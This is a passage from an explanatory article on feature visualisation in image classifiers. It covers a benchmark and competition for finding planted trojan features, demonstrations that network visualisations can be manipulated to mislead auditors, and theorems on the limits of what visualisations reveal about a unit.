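Combining all nine methods gave the best average, 49%, but this was not significantly better than the best single method. On the fork, the combined set scored 88%, so people mostly recovered from the misleading pictures. On the strawberry patch, it scored 35%, well below the best single method's 69%.

Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the questions, since an automatic judge would be much cheaper than 1,000 participants. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was highest, at 21%, with Fourier images of the output unit, which had not helped people at all. It was lowest, at 6%, with the BigGAN images that had helped people most. CLIP was close to guessing overall, so its ranking is weak evidence about the methods, but it shows that a model's ability to read these images can differ greatly from a person's. On a different task, naming the class that an image shows,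 both CLIP and people did best with VITAL's images.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on an easier version of the problem, using photographs that already contained a planted patch. Only one method consistently located the patch better than a simple edge detector. Feature visualisation does have the advantage of not requiring a photograph of the problem in advance.

### The 2024 competition

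The same group then ran a competition on the benchmark, with 49% as the record to beat. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* predicted that strongly regularised methods would do well because people can recognise the planted features. This is a fair expectation, but the benchmark is biased towards methods with a strong prior for recognisable objects, because the right answer is always a recognisable object or texture.

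Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the entries. Besides the 12 known features, participants could guess four secret ones, all ordinary objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The ranking on the known features comes from MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page:

| Entry | How it explains the network | Rank | Secret features found |
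|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a BigGAN with adjusted weights | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | An optimised patch, captioned by CLIP and redrawn by a diffusion model | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A list of words, with no image | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimised pixels with light penalties and random transformations | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Real image patches | – | 1 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 set a new record. FEUD made the most realistic images, according to the competition report, but it came second and misidentified the carrot as a basket. TextCAVs found all four secret features without generating images. It uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how much moving in that direction would change the class score.

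Both entries that found all four secret features compared the altered network with a clean one. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more sensitive the altered network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was. RFLA-Gen2 looked at differences between the predictions of an altered network and a clean one. The comparison probably helped a great deal, because it separates the planted feature from everything the class normally responds to, but an engineer searching for an unknown flaw may have no clean copy to use.

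The entries show why that separation is difficult. Prototype Generation found that maximising the class score tended to hide the planted features behind the stronger features of the real class. Replacing the score with a measure of similarity between directions didn't fix the problem. SNAFUE seems to have made the same mistake with "punching bag", where the guess was boxing gloves but the planted feature was a potted plant. A picture of boxing gloves may accurately show what the network associates with punching bags, but it doesn't reveal the planted flaw.

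The methods continued to fail on styles. In the 2023 results, TABOR had the highest average on styles, at 27%. The competition announcement gives TABOR as its example of a weak prior, and for the styles Casper and colleagues had relaxed its penalties further so that the change could cover the whole image. Though poor, this result is in the expected direction, with strong priors doing best on objects and losing their advantage on other features.

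The benchmark has other limits. Planted features tend to create unusually strong associations, so they may be much easier to find than natural flaws. The multiple-choice format shows people the right answer among eight options, and there are only 12 features. Casper and colleagues therefore don't consider failure on the benchmark strong evidence that a tool has no value.

### Images unrelated to ordinary behaviour

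A person can also read a visualisation correctly and still be wrong about the network, if the network processes the optimised image differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can arrange this deliberately. They added a small classifier to Inception-V1 that distinguishes, with 99.49% accuracy, photographs from images produced during activation maximisation. The altered unit gives its original response to photographs, but when the input looks like an optimised image, it gives the response of a different unit that the attacker chooses. In one case, the visualisation became the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

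Their second trick needs no classifier. They added a component to each unit of one ResNet-50 layer that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything that photographs produce. Activation maximisation easily exceeds this threshold, so all 512 units ended up with nearly identical visualisations. The network's accuracy didn't change. An auditor who received such a network from its developer could not rely on the visualisations.

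Both tricks rely on optimised images differing from photographs, either in appearance or in the activations they produce. A regulariser that removes these differences should make the tricks harder. For example, VITAL's images excite hidden units about as strongly as the most activating photographs do, so a component that responds only beyond the natural range probably wouldn't activate. But an attacker who knows which method the auditor will use could train the hidden classifier on that method's images.

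### Processing paths in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether unaltered networks show something similar. For Inception-V1's class outputs, whose meaning is known, they compared the activations that a visualisation of a class produces in every layer with those that photographs of the same class produce. They measured similarity with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

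The similarity score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, the activations for a photograph of a crocodile were as similar to those for a dog or a pizza as to those for the crocodile visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes photographs and visualisations largely along different paths, which casts doubt on how far the visualisations explain how the network processes photographs.

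The finding is worrying, but this scale may exaggerate it. Early layers respond to edges and colours at particular places, and two photographs of crocodiles share few of those. The distance between 0 and 1 may therefore be small in early layers, and unusual colours or repeated patterns in the visualisation could be enough to lower the score. The test also used the standard Fourier method, and other regularisers might do better, especially VITAL, which matches the activations of photographs directly. Prototype Generation also aims for natural internal paths, but it finished last in the competition, perhaps because planted features are rare by design.

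A unit can even have a normal-looking visualisation and no function. In a standard ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels (0.69%) that never became active on any ImageNet training photograph, though Inception-V1 had none. The visualisations of these silent channels looked no different from those of other channels. A search for dataset examples would expose a silent channel immediately, since no photograph activates it. More generally, a unit's function depends on the later units that receive its output, while activation maximisation shows only what excites the unit.

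### What no regulariser can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved how little the most and least exciting images determine about a unit. The two-pixel unit 2x₁ − x₂ shows why. If each pixel lies between 0 and 1, its highest activation is 2, at (1, 0), and its lowest is −1, at (0, 1). Now take a second unit that computes x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. It has the same highest activation at the same image, and the same lowest activation at the same image:

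| Image (x₁, x₂) | 2x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The middle of the range is 0.5. For the all-white image (1, 1), the first unit is nearer its maximum and the second nearer its minimum. For the all-black image, the reverse is true. A person who sees only the two extreme images and their activations cannot tell the units apart, so any rule for predicting the response to a white image will be wrong for one of the units.

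The theorems extend this to neural networks in general, including trained ones. If a unit's activation ranges from f_min to f_max, then guessing the midpoint for every image gives an error of at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

No method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to the easier question of whether an image's activation is nearer the unit's maximum or minimum. That question is similar to the task used by Borowski and colleagues. Guarantees require strong assumptions, such as that the unit is constant, that it is linear with a single input, or that there is a known, small limit on how fast its activation can change.

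These worst-case results show that the prediction fails on some image, which need not look like a photograph. People in the studies above still predicted responses better than chance, presumably because units in trained networks are not arbitrary and because people know a lot about the objects in photographs. But the theorems do mean that a visualisation cannot be treated as proof of what a unit does.

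A better regulariser may choose an image that resembles the photographs the viewer cares about, but one image still does not show how the unit responds to other images. Showing several different images, along with photographs that excite the unit weakly or not at all, gives the viewer more information than improving a single picture. For the two-pixel units, adding the white image is enough to tell them apart.

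Geirhos and colleagues suggest changing the networks instead, by building in structure that makes visualisations reliable. They offer preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier for people to interpret. For units of Inception-V1, they started from a strongly exciting photograph, followed the gradient, and measured the angle by which its direction changed between steps. A small angle means that the unit is almost linear there. Units whose gradient turned less over the first two steps tended to be those people had understood better in a separate experiment, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. Over all 512 steps, the correlation weakened to −0.13 and was no longer significant.
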